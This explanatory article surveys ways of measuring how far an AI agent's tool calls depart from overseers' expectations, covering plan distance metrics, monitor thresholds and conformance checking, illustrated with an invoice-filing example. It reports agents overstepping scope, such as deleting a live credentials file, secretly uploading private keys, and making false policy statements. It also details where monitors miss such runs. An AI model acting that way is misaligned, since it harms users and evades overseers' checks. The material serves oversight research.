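# Measuring how far an AI agent's actions depart from what its overseers expected

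## What does it mean for an agent to stray from what its overseer anticipated?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. A developer connects the model to tools, such as an email account, a file system or a web browser, and the model chooses which tools to use, with what inputs and in what order. People now give agents whole jobs, such as repairing a program or sorting an inbox. They usually describe the job in a sentence or two and leave the steps to the agent, which may then do the job in a way nobody had in mind. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic delegation failure" for cases where an agent acts for a user but departs from how the user expected it to carry out the task. They found at least one such failure described in 4,367 of 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents.

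The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for the agent's actions, whether or not they watch each one. An overseer who cannot watch everything might compare a record of what the agent did with a statement of what it should have done, and measure the difference. How useful that measurement is depends on what the record includes, what it is compared with, and what kind of departure the overseer wants to catch.

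### What the agent does and what its record holds

An agent works in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool, takes in the result and chooses the next call. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the record after *t* rounds of this loop as

τ_t = ((a_1, o_1), …, (a_t, o_t)),

where a_i is the agent's action at step i and o_i is what came back. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task and on τ_t. Two runs of the same task can therefore differ by chance, and an odd result early on can change everything after it. The complete record is the trajectory, or run.

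Each tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the agent passes to it. For send_email, the arguments are a recipient and a body. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) treats the name and the arguments as separate layers of behaviour. In a comparison with the expected calls, a structural difference is a difference in which tools the agent called or in what order, and an argument difference is a difference in the values it passed to an expected tool.

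The trajectory omits some of what happens on the computer. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a helper script which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The trajectory shows one command, but not the files the script opened or the server it contacted, so a comparison based on the trajectory would miss the theft. The paper's system monitors the operating system instead, which captures this activity but requires running the agent inside a special isolated environment.

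### An invoice, handled four ways

Suppose an agent must find an invoice in the user's email, file it and tell Dana, a colleague. The overseer expects four calls. The table shows the expected run and four other possible runs.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | search_email, read_email, save_file, send_email | |
| A | search_email, search_email, read_email, list_folder, save_file, send_email | A second search and a look at the folder, both harmless |
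| B | search_email, read_email, save_file, send_email | The message goes to an outside address |
| C | search_email, read_email, save_file, delete_email, send_email | The agent deletes the original email before sending |
| D | search_email, read_email, save_file, send_email | The message to Dana has other wording |

Runs A and C differ from the expected run in structure, while Runs B and D differ only in an argument. Most overseers would want to hear about B and C but wouldn't be concerned by A and D. So neither structure nor arguments alone are enough to identify the runs that matter.

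### What a run can be compared with

The reference is whatever represents the overseer's expectation. The most explicit kind is a plan that the overseer approved before the run began. People do seem to read plans, since users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). But agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then passed it to an ordinary step-by-step agent loop. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, only 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model, carried out the planned steps in order. Their check allowed any extra actions between the planned steps. By that rule, Run A and Run C both follow their plans, even though Run C includes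 a deletion.

Many overseers never approve a plan but have a rough mental model of how the agent does things. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) scores a plan by how close it comes to the nearest plan that fits such a model. This model is an awkward reference because people may learn what is in it only when the agent contradicts it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. When asked to draw up a two-day schedule, the agent also saved it as a file, and eight students remarked on the file with surprise. Probably none of them had considered beforehand whether the agent would save one.

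An organisation may not mind which route the agent takes as long as it follows certain rules. The reference is then a permitted process. For the invoice, the rules might require the agent to read an email before filing its attachment and forbid it to send company documents to outsiders. Bühler and colleagues separate obligations, which a run ought to meet, from prohibitions, which it must never break. A single call can break a prohibition, but a monitor can be sure that the agent has neglected an obligation only once the run is over. Rules also differ in how much of the trajectory a monitor needs to check them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts them into rules that concern only the current call, rules that depend on data from earlier in the run (such as where a payee's details came from), rules that also limit how far back the earlier event may be, and rules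 that depend on the meaning of free text. Its formal method does not cover the last kind.

When nobody has written rules for an agent, a log of its past normal runs can serve instead. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) defines a normal run as one with a familiar structure and a sequence of calls that is coherent for the task. It describes a clinic agent that looks up a patient's symptoms and then picks a department. A run that picks the department before looking up the symptoms is abnormal because it breaks the usual order. A run that keeps the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat is also abnormal, because the department doesn't fit the symptoms.

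The last reference is the scope, the set of actions that the user or overseer has authorised, explicitly or by implication. Software settings can define part of it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes modes that set what the company's coding agent may do without asking first. The agent has to infer the rest, and it goes wrong more often when it does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that were identical except that one version spelled out the scope. The agent overstepped the scope in 0.0% of runs when it was spelled out and in 17.1% when it was not.

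*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways an agent can overstep: wider access to data, use of a tool for another purpose, effects on people or things outside the task, and activity that continues after a one-off task should have ended. It also distinguishes breaking an explicit prohibition from crossing an implicit line, such as taking a high-risk action without the confirmation it called for. Even careful readers can disagree about where an implicit line falls. In a test from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a performer asked an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator judged the additions out of scope, but the AI judge, a language model that evaluates trajectories, accepted them. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs, so such cases were rare in that sample. A better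 record would not help resolve them, because both judges already had a complete record of what the agent sent.

A run can match one reference and violate another. Run A departs from the expected list of calls but stays well within the scope. Run B uses exactly the expected tools in the expected order and would look ordinary beside a log of past tool sequences, but it breaks the rule against sending things outside.

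Measured cases of this kind are common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs in which agents served simulated airline and shop customers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes contained a procedural violation. These violations include false statements about company policy and disregard of a customer's stated wishes, so the figure covers more than forbidden actions. Bühler and colleagues found a milder version among benchmark tasks on which an agent passed the tests in all three runs. In 18% of those tasks the agent also did something unrelated to the task, and in 17% it did not use the guidance that the developers had supplied.

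### Unexpected, mistaken, unauthorised, harmful

People often discuss four properties of a run together, but a monitor built to detect one may be poor at detecting the others. A run is unexpected if it differs from what the overseer anticipated, mistaken if the agent gets something wrong about the task or the world, unauthorised if it includes an action outside the scope, and harmful if it leaves somebody worse off.

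Run A is only unexpected. A run can also be only mistaken. Suppose the overseer approves a plan to search for the invoice under the supplier's old name. The agent does so, finds nothing and reports that no invoice has arrived. It made only the approved calls and nobody has lost anything, but the report is false. Following a bad plan is a problem for programming agents too. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan.

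A run can also be unauthorised and have nothing else wrong with it. Suppose the overseer has told the agent to stay out of last year's folder, but the agent looks in it every week. Looking there is outside its scope, even though it no longer surprises anyone, the filing is correct and no information leaks.

Pochampally and colleagues' study offers some evidence that people feel this difference. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part, though most thought the content adequate or good. This evidence has two limitations. Students rated this task's success at 3.70 out of 5, the lowest of the five tasks, so quality may have influenced their view. The task also called for the agent to send the email. One student acknowledged this but still wanted the agent to stop before sending,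 which suggests that users see asking for an outcome as separate from authorising the final act.

An agent can cause harm without straying from what its overseer anticipated, as when a user orders it to delete customer records from a live database and it deletes exactly those records. When Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions of its coding agent, it graded the severity of harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on separate scales, to avoid confusing such cases with those where the agent acted on its own initiative.

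The properties usually overlap. Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy a directory of five files. Claude Code deleted all five, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The stated task counted as done because the rubbish was gone, but the run was both unauthorised and harmful. Such a deletion can have more than one cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Both can produce identical tool calls.

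Authorisation in particular can't be determined from the calls. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers agents that employees run without company approval, describes authorisation as "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". The same holds for a single call. If Dana reads mail at a private address and the overseer has said so, Run B is fine, with no change to its trajectory. A comparison can detect the difference only if somebody has included that fact in the reference.

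Users report failures on both sides of these distinctions. Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 failures from Reddit. In 13.0% of them the agent broke an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from the agreed or expected course, in 7.5% it acted beyond the task's scope, and in 2.5% it exposed information. These percentages reflect what people chose to post about. When 73 experienced users were shown examples and asked how often they had met each failure, their answers bore no relation to the Reddit ranking.

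### From a distance to an alarm

A distance is a number that expresses how different a trajectory is from its reference, usually scaled from 0 for identical to 1. There are many formulas, and they disagree about what counts as a large difference. To act on a distance, a monitor needs a threshold, the value above which it raises an alarm. Its performance then comes down to four counts. In this invented example a monitor has checked 1,000 runs:

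| | Truly bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No alarm | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly bad runs that raise an alarm, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that raise one, which is 60 of 950, or about 6%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 of 100. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are truly bad, 5%. The same measures apply to single calls. The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, but they give very different impressions of this monitor, because it flags few of the acceptable runs and yet most of its alarms are wrong.

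Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also disturbs more good ones. Other kinds of monitor face the same tradeoff, including the one Anthropic built for its coding agent. Its quick first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage that rechecks flagged calls cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17% (83% sensitivity). These rates come from 10,000 ordinary calls and 52 overeager ones. Because Anthropic collected the two sets separately, their sizes don't show how common overeager calls are, so nobody can calculate the monitor's precision from them.

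All four measures also depend on who filled in the "truly bad" column and what they counted as bad. If they counted unexpected behaviour, Run A belongs in that column and flagging it is correct, but if they counted only unauthorised or harmful behaviour, flagging it is a false alarm.

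## How is the distance between an expected plan and an observed one calculated?

A monitor needs a formula that turns two lists of calls into one number before it can apply a threshold. Most of these formulas predate tool-using agents and come from automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The program uses a formal model in which each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the action is possible) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). Some planning researchers compared plans because they wanted a new plan to stay close to an old one, while others wanted a set of plans that were far apart.

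### Why planning researchers needed distances

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, dealt with plans that stop working partway through, because the world differs from what the planner assumed or because the goal has changed. The planner can then start again from scratch or repair the plan it has. Fox and colleagues argued that the replacement should resemble the original, and called this resemblance stability, a term that comes from control theory according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). In their experiments, repair preserved more of the old plan than replanning did, and it was also more efficient. Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, explain that large changes to a plan can cause surprise, irritation and wasted effort. They give Fox and colleagues' measure as

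D_stability(P, Q) = |P \ Q| + |Q \ P|

where P and Q are the actions of the two plans and |P \ Q| is the number of actions in P that are missing from Q.

Most of the other formulas came from work with the opposite aim, diverse planning. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, describe a web service that needs a fallback plan unlikely to fail at the same time as the first, and a security analyst who wants to list different ways an intruder could attack. They scaled their distances from 0 to 1 and proposed comparing plans by their actions, by the situations they pass through, or by how each action makes later ones possible. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used all three distances to compare a robot's plan with the plan a human observer expects, and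 fitted them to people's ratings. This use is much closer to an overseer's problem, so the next three formulas follow the 2016 versions. P is the expected plan and Q is the observed run.

### Actions, causal links and states

Action-set distance compares the distinct actions in each plan:

d_action(P, Q) = 1 − |A(P) ∩ A(Q)| / |A(P) ∪ A(Q)|

A(P) is the set of actions in P, so the fraction is the number of actions the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the invoice example, the expected run uses four tools. Run A also uses list_folder and Run C also uses delete_email, so each scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. Runs B and D score 0. The formula is easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of what the tools do, but for the same reason it counts a deletion the same as a look at a folder. It also ignores order and repetition, so Run A's second search doesn't affect its score.

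These scores compare only tool names. In planning, an action normally includes the objects it acts on, so driving truck 0 and driving truck 1 are different actions. If two calls count as the same only when their arguments also match, Runs B and D each share three of five distinct calls with the expected run and score 0.40. Run A scores 0.33 if its second search uses new words. Run C, which includes the deletion, stays at 0.20 and is now the closest of the four to the expected run.

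Another choice is whether to count repeated actions. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, point out that planners can implement the same metric differently, and that one well-known planner counts repetitions, which the usual definition ignores. Counting repetitions raises Run A's score on tool names from 0.20 to 0.33. Two monitors that both report "action distance" may therefore give different scores for the same run.

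Causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links between actions. A causal link ⟨a, p, b⟩ means that action a makes fact p true and a later action b requires p. Srivastava and colleagues included this distance because neighbouring actions in a plan can be unrelated.

To calculate this distance for the invoice, somebody has to write down what each tool needs and produces. Suppose searching locates the email, reading needs a located email and produces the attachment, saving needs the attachment and produces a filed invoice, and messaging Dana needs a filed invoice. The expected run then has three links. Run A has the same three links and scores 0, as long as nothing depends on the folder listing. Run C adds a fourth link, because the agent had to locate the email before deleting it, and scores 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

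This ranks the deletion above the harmless extra steps, which neither version of action-set distance did. But the result is fragile. If the agent used the folder listing to choose a file name, Run A gains a link and also scores 0.25. If the links name only tools, Runs B and D both score 0. The measure also ignores any action that neither needs nor supplies a listed fact. And it requires a formal list of each tool's preconditions and effects, while agents' tools usually come with a prose description instead.

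State-sequence distance compares the situation after each step:

d_state(P, Q) = (1/n) × [d(s_1, s′_1) + … + d(s_n′, s′_n′) + (n − n′)]

Here n is the length of the longer plan and n′ the length of the shorter. Each state s is a set of facts, and d(s, s′) is 1 minus the share of facts the two states have in common. Each step without a counterpart adds the maximum difference of 1. This is one of several possible conventions, and *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) considers two for sequences of unequal length. Because the comparison uses only states, and not how the agent brought them about, it works even for plans written in different formats.

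Suppose the relevant facts are that the original email is in the mailbox, the agent has located it, the agent has read it, the invoice is on file, and Dana knows. The first is true from the start, and each expected call adds one more. In Run B, the last call instead adds the fact that an outsider knows. The scores are 0.50 for Run A, 0.28 for Run C, 0.08 for Run B and 0 for Run D. Run A has the worst score because its second search changes nothing, so every later state fails to match the expected one, and because its last two steps have no counterpart in the expected plan. The formula still separates the wrong recipient from the reworded message, because the facts include who knows but not how the message was phrased.

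Comparing only the final states ranks the runs better, with distances of 0.33 for Run B, 0.20 for Run C and 0 for both A and D. This is largely due to which facts were listed. If the list had covered only what the task asked for, that the invoice was filed and Dana was informed, the deletion would not have changed the distance. A comparison of final states also leaves out anything the agent undoes before it finishes, such as making a folder public for a few minutes.

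Srivastava and colleagues showed with a small example that these three ways of comparing plans can give contradictory results. The example has three plans that reach the same goals. The parallel plan takes three actions at once, the sequential plan takes the same three one after another, and the substitute plan is also sequential but replaces two of the actions. The parallel and sequential plans are identical when compared by action sets or causal links, while the substitute plan is different. The sequential and substitute plans are identical when compared by states, while the parallel plan is different.

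### Edit distance and argument overlap

Several recent evaluations of tool-using agents use edit distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein devised in the 1960s for codes that lose or gain symbols in transmission. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table. D(i, j), the cost of matching the first i expected calls with the first j observed ones, is the smallest of

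- D(i − 1, j) + 1, if the agent left out an expected call
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, if the agent added a call
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + s, if the two calls correspond, where s is 0 for the same tool and 1 for a different one

The normalised version divides the result by the length of the longer sequence:

d_edit(P, Q) = ED(P, Q) / max(|P|, |Q|)

*CostBench* (2025), a test of whether agents find the cheapest way to complete a task, uses this formula to measure how far an agent's path is from the correct one. *GRAFT* (2026) reports both this distance and a score that ignores order. The two can differ a lot. If the agent wrote to Dana before filing the invoice instead of after, but otherwise acted as expected, the action-set distance would be 0 and the edit distance would be 2/4 = 0.50.

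When runs are compared by tool name, Run A needs two insertions and scores 2/6 = 0.33, Run C needs one and scores 1/5 = 0.20, and Runs B and D score 0. The harmless run therefore gets the worst score, and the run that sent a message to an outside address gets a perfect one. No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch Run C also flags Run A. Dividing by length also shrinks the score for a single bad call in a long run, so one unexpected delete call among 49 expected calls scores only 0.02.

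Edit distance on tool names ignores arguments, so evaluators often add a separate measure for them. Yagubyan compares the calls at each step by their key-value pairs, such as "recipient: Dana". Turned into a distance, the measure is

d_arg(P, Q) = 1 − the average, over steps i, of |f(p_i) ∩ f(q_i)| / |f(p_i) ∪ f(q_i)|

where f(p_i) is the set of key-value pairs in the i-th call of P. Suppose every call in the invoice example has two arguments. In Run B, the final call has the right body and the wrong recipient. The expected and observed calls share one pair out of three distinct pairs, so their distance is 2/3. The other three calls match, and the average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 2/3)/4 = 0.17. In Run D the recipient is right and the body is different, and the same arithmetic gives 0.17. The formula counts mismatched values without regard to what they are for. Exact matching also makes a one-word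 change to the body as large a difference as a completely new message.

Matching calls by position creates a problem for longer runs. Run A's extra search shifts everything after it, so the formula compares the expected read with a search, the expected save with a read, and the expected email with the folder listing. Yagubyan's measure treats calls to different tools as having no overlap, so Run A scores 0.75, by far the highest of the four. Run C scores 0.25 because the formula compares its deletion with the expected email. Its email comes fifth, where the expected run has no call, so the formula doesn't check the recipient.

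*Agent WARPP* (2025) matches arguments by tool name, which avoids the shift. Run A then has all eight expected values, so its distance is 0. Runs B and D each have one wrong value in eight, so their distances are about 0.13. But Run C's distance also falls to 0, because the deletion has no expected call to match.

*AgentLTL* (2026) combines structure and arguments in one edit distance. A missing, added or different tool adds 1 to the distance, and the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. The distance, not divided by length, is 2 for Run A, 1 for Run C, and 0.5 for Runs B and D. The paper turns this distance d into a training reward of exp(−d), which is 0.14 for Run A, 0.37 for Run C, and 0.61 for Runs B and D. If this were the only reward, an agent would receive more than four times as much for writing to an outsider as for searching twice and looking in a folder.

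The table lists the distances so far, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The causal-link and state rows depend on the facts assumed above.

| Measure | A: extra search and folder listing | B: outside address | C: deletion | D: new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action sets, tool names only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Action sets, with arguments | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Causal links | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
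| State sequence | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Final state only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Edit distance, tool names only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Argument distance, by step | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Only the comparison of final states places both B and C above both A and D.

### Compression distance

Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, objected that earlier distances lacked a theoretical basis and could give inconsistent results on the same plans. They proposed measuring how surprising one plan is to somebody who already has the other, using a theory about the length of computer programs. In this theory, K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces text x from text y, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from nothing.

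*Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the idea with pictures. A photograph and its negative are close, because "invert every pixel" turns either into the other. Turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* takes a long description, but the reverse takes a short one. To get the same distance in both directions, the theory uses the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x).

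No program can calculate K in general, but ordinary file compression gives an approximation. With C(x) as the compressed length of x, and xy as the two texts placed end to end, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two run records are similar, a compressor can encode most of the second by referring back to the first, so the two compressed together are hardly longer than one alone. For example, if each record compresses to 200 bytes and the two together compress to 220, their distance is the extra 20 bytes divided by 200, or 0.10. The calculation takes account of names, arguments and order, and needs no model of the domain.

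The compression-based distance also responds to meaningless differences in text. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) notes that naming and the way a plan is written down affect the result. In the invoice example, a rewritten message probably contains more new text than a changed address, so Run D would probably be farther from the expected run than Run B. A second search that repeats the first would add very little to the distance. Runs of four or five calls are also short for a compressor, which works by finding repetition.

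### How the formulas fail

*Behaviour Planning* summarises Goldman and Kuter's criticism as a failure to meet the usual conditions for a distance. One condition is identity, meaning that only identical things have a distance of 0, and action-set distance fails it by giving 0 to any reordering of a plan. Another is symmetry, meaning that the distance from P to Q equals the distance from Q to P. Some scores for agents are one-sided by design, such as the share of expected calls that appear in the observed run in the right order, which is used in *Agent WARPP*. Run A contains all four expected calls, but the expected run contains only four of Run A's six, so the score depends on which run is treated as the expected one.

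The remaining condition is the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two sequences be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third sequence. Normalised edit distance can violate it. For example, take the sequences (read, save), (read, save, read) and (save, read). The second is at distance 1/3 from each of the others, but the first and third are at distance 2/2 = 1 from each other, which is more than 1/3 + 1/3. A monitor that uses this measure therefore can't treat a run as close to the approved plan just because it is close to a past run that was close to the plan.

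Researchers found other failures when they used distances to guide a search. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, observed that a truck driving back and forth between two places can increase a delivery plan's distance from another plan without limit under the stability measure. Their planner, guided by that measure, tended to add actions the goal did not need.

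Roberts and colleagues found that two common metrics could not tell similar plans apart or identify plans with unnecessary actions. They introduced a measure called uniqueness, which excludes a plan if it has the same actions as another plan in a different order, or is another plan with extra actions added. In their tests on eight crate-moving problems, a planner guided by the stability distance produced 1,848 plans, of which 54 were unique. A planner that chose its moves at random produced 4,517 plans on the same kind of problem, of which 3,181 were unique.

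This remedy treats extra actions as padding, which is a problem for an overseer. Runs A and C both contain the whole expected plan plus extra actions, so uniqueness classes both as versions of that plan, and the deletion in Run C doesn't affect the result. Roberts and colleagues' other measure of padding, the parsimony ratio, divides the length of the shortest plan contained in a run by the length of the run. If the four expected calls are the shortest plan, Run A scores 4/6 = 0.67 and Run C scores 4/5 = 0.80, so the run with the deletion looks more efficient. Katz and Sohrabi suggest that state similarity and uniqueness together overcome some of the main weaknesses of the stability measure. In this example, however, uniqueness can't separate A from C, and comparing state sequences still puts A farther from the expected plan.

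### Would measures of meaning do better?

Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, argued that measures of form can mislead because plans that look different can mean the same thing. Bryce instead compared plans using landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. Some landmarks can be met in more than one way, such as "the parcel is on truck 1 or truck 2", and plans differ in which option they satisfy. Extra actions affect this distance less than they affect the older measures. Bryce found that plans with a high landmark distance also had a high action-set distance, but many plans with a high action-set distance met much the same landmarks.

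In the invoice example, the landmarks would be finding and reading an email, filing an invoice and informing Dana. Run A reaches all of them, so its false alarm disappears. Run C also reaches all of them, and its deletion goes largely uncounted because extra actions have little effect on landmark distance. Run B misses the last landmark because Dana is never told about the invoice, but if the agent had written to both Dana and the outsider, the distance would be 0.

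*Monitoring Plan Optimality using Landmarks and Domain Independent Heuristics*, by Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, uses landmarks for the opposite purpose, to detect observed actions that do not contribute to a goal. Such a monitor would probably catch the deletion, but it would probably also flag the second search and the folder listing, which would bring back the false alarm on Run A.

*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares plans by when they achieve each part of the goal. In one test case, two plans move crates in exactly the same way but use different trucks. Comparing their sets of actions gives a similarity of 0.25, while the new measure gives 1 (identical). In another case, the plans contain the same actions but complete the parts of the goal in a different order, so only the new measure distinguishes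 them.

The measure represents each plan as a string, with a letter for each step that achieves a subgoal and an X for each step that does not. The distance is the number of positions where the two strings differ, divided by the length of the longer string. With F for filing and T for telling Dana, the expected run is XXFT, Run A is XXXXFT, Run C is XXFXT and Run B is XXFX. If positions beyond the end of the shorter string count as differences, the distances are 0.67 for A, 0.40 for C, 0.25 for B and 0 for D. Run A is again the worst, because it achieves the same subgoals later than expected. Dropping the Xs removes that penalty, but it also makes Run C identical to the expected run.

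Their other proposal compares which actions depend on each other. It can distinguish between two plans that contain the same actions, but it gave the two truck plans a similarity of 0.14, lower than the score from comparing their action sets.

Another approach keeps edit distance but changes how much each edit adds to the distance. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) weights edits by the importance of the tool, which it estimates from the tool's position in a graph of how tools connect. Replacing a tool with one that has a similar name and description adds less. The importance weights could make the invoice example worse. Many tasks continue from a search, so search_email has many outgoing connections, while little follows from a deletion. An extra search might then add more distance than an extra deletion, because the graph reflects a tool's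 importance for completing tasks and contains no information about the damage it can do.

Coman and Muñoz-Avila's solution was to let people who know the domain decide which differences matter. In a war game, a battering ram and a catapult are different objects but both are siege engines, so their "qualitative" distance can treat attacks with either as the same. Their experiments used a very simple rule, in which two plans are at distance 1 if they attack with different types of unit and at distance 0 otherwise. They ran the resulting plans in the game and counted the different scores in each set of four. On two of the five problems, every set based on the qualitative distance produced three different scores, and every set based on the stability distance produced two. On a third problem, all the qualitative sets produced four, while the stability sets produced two, four and three. These numbers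 are small, but the plans did differ more in their consequences when the distance included some knowledge of the game.

A qualitative distance would fix the problem in the invoice example. An overseer could give searching, reading and listing a weight of 0, give deleting a weight of 1, and compare recipients by whether they belong to the company. Runs A and D would then score 0, and B and C would score 1. But this works only because the overseer decided in advance that deletions and outside recipients matter. A harmful action that nobody thought to include would add nothing to the score.

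Keeping the formula but changing the reference plan is also a partial fix. Kulkarni and colleagues compare the robot's plan with the nearest member of a set of expected plans. If the overseer's set includes a version with a repeated search and a folder listing, Run A's distance falls to 0 on every measure in the table, provided its arguments match too. Run C still scores 0.20 on edit distance. The set has to cover the harmless variations an agent is likely to produce, and their number depends on how much its normal runs differ.

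### Distance from a correct solution

Programming agents suit this approach because tests can identify correct outcomes. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, measure how far an agent's code is from a known repair at each moment of a run. They ignore which tools the agent called and look at the state of the files. From each state they extract φ(x), the set of textual changes relative to the original code. The distance at time t is

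D(t) = the minimum, over correct solutions x*, of 1 − |φ(x(t)) ∩ φ(x*)| / |φ(x*)|

The distance starts at 1, when the agent has changed nothing, and reaches 0 when the code contains every change in one of the correct solutions. Suppose the nearest solution has six changed lines. When the agent has written two of them, the distance is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, and when it has written three, the distance is 0.50. If it then removes one of the three, the distance returns to 0.67.

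Gupta and colleagues call such a reversal backtracking and measure it as the current distance minus the best distance so far, which is 0.17 here. They prove that the average distance over many runs equals the average best distance plus the average backtracking. This matters because, of two agents with the same average distance, one may progress slowly while the other finds parts of the solution and loses them again.

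The method was applied to about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four benchmarks. Families of models differed in how much they backtracked, how often they edited and tested, and when they moved from exploring to writing code. These differences were stable across benchmarks and appeared even between models that solved similar shares of the tasks. A distance can therefore reveal differences in how agents work that don't appear in their success rates.

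The formula divides by the size of the correct solution, so extra changes don't increase the distance. Gupta and colleagues designed it this way deliberately and rely on the tests to check whether those changes are harmless. An agent that repaired the fault and also deleted an unrelated file would still have a distance of 0 if the tests passed, which is the programming equivalent of Run C. The set of correct solutions is also incomplete, since nobody can list every correct way to repair a program. The researchers use a finite collection of verified repairs, so an agent that finds a sound repair unlike any of them can have a distance far from 0.

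The measure also does not capture where a solution came from. Gupta and colleagues found that the public version of one benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, exposed later versions of the code to the agents, which inflated success rates by up to 6.9% for the affected models. An agent that copied the repair from those versions could go from 1 to 0 in a single edit, with no backtracking, and would score better on this measure than an agent that found the repair by trial and error.

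## How can a run be compared with a permitted process instead of a single plan?

An overseer who tries to list every acceptable way of handling the invoice soon has a long list. The agent might search once or five times, and might or might not look in the folder, and each combination is a separate plan. A process model covers them all at once. It specifies which sequences of steps are allowed, including loops, optional steps and steps that can happen in either order. For the invoice it could be

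search_email (one or more times) → read_email → list_folder (optional) → save_file → send_email

Conformance checking compares recorded sequences of events with a model of the permitted process. It is part of process mining, which uses the logs of business systems to find out how organisations really handle orders, claims or patients. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) treats an agent's trajectory as one of these logs, with each tool call as an event.

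### Rules, tokens and alignments

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques: rule checking, token replay and alignment. Each produces a fitness score, normally from 0 to 1, that measures how well a run conforms.

Rule checking breaks the model into separate rules. A rule can limit how often a step occurs, require one step to follow another, or allow only one of two alternatives. For the invoice, the rules might be that the agent reads an email before it saves a file, saves exactly one file, and afterwards sends exactly one message. The fitness depends on the share of rules that the run breaks. All four invoice runs satisfy all three rules, even Run C, because a set of rules allows anything it doesn't forbid and none of these rules mentions deletion.

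Token replay treats the model as a board on which tokens move from position to position. Each call consumes a token at the position before it and produces one at the position after it. Suppose an agent searches, skips the reading, saves a file and writes to Dana. The search moves the token to "email located". Saving needs a token at a later position, which has none, so the algorithm adds one and records it as missing. The run then finishes normally, but the first token is still at "email located", so the algorithm records it as remaining. Including the token produced at the start and the one consumed at the end, the replay produced four tokens and consumed four. With one missing and one remaining, the fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

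Replay has trouble with optional steps. When the agent doesn't list the folder, the token has to pass that step invisibly. *FoldA* (2025) notes that replay struggled with invisible steps and sometimes introduced behaviour that the model did not allow. Run C raises another difficulty because the board has no delete_email step for the token to move through.

Alignment, the current standard, searches for the permitted sequence that is closest to the run. It pairs the two sequences using three kinds of move:

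- In a synchronous move, the run and the model take the same step together.
- In a log move, the run contains a call that has no counterpart in the model at that point.
- In a model move, the model requires a step that is missing from the run.

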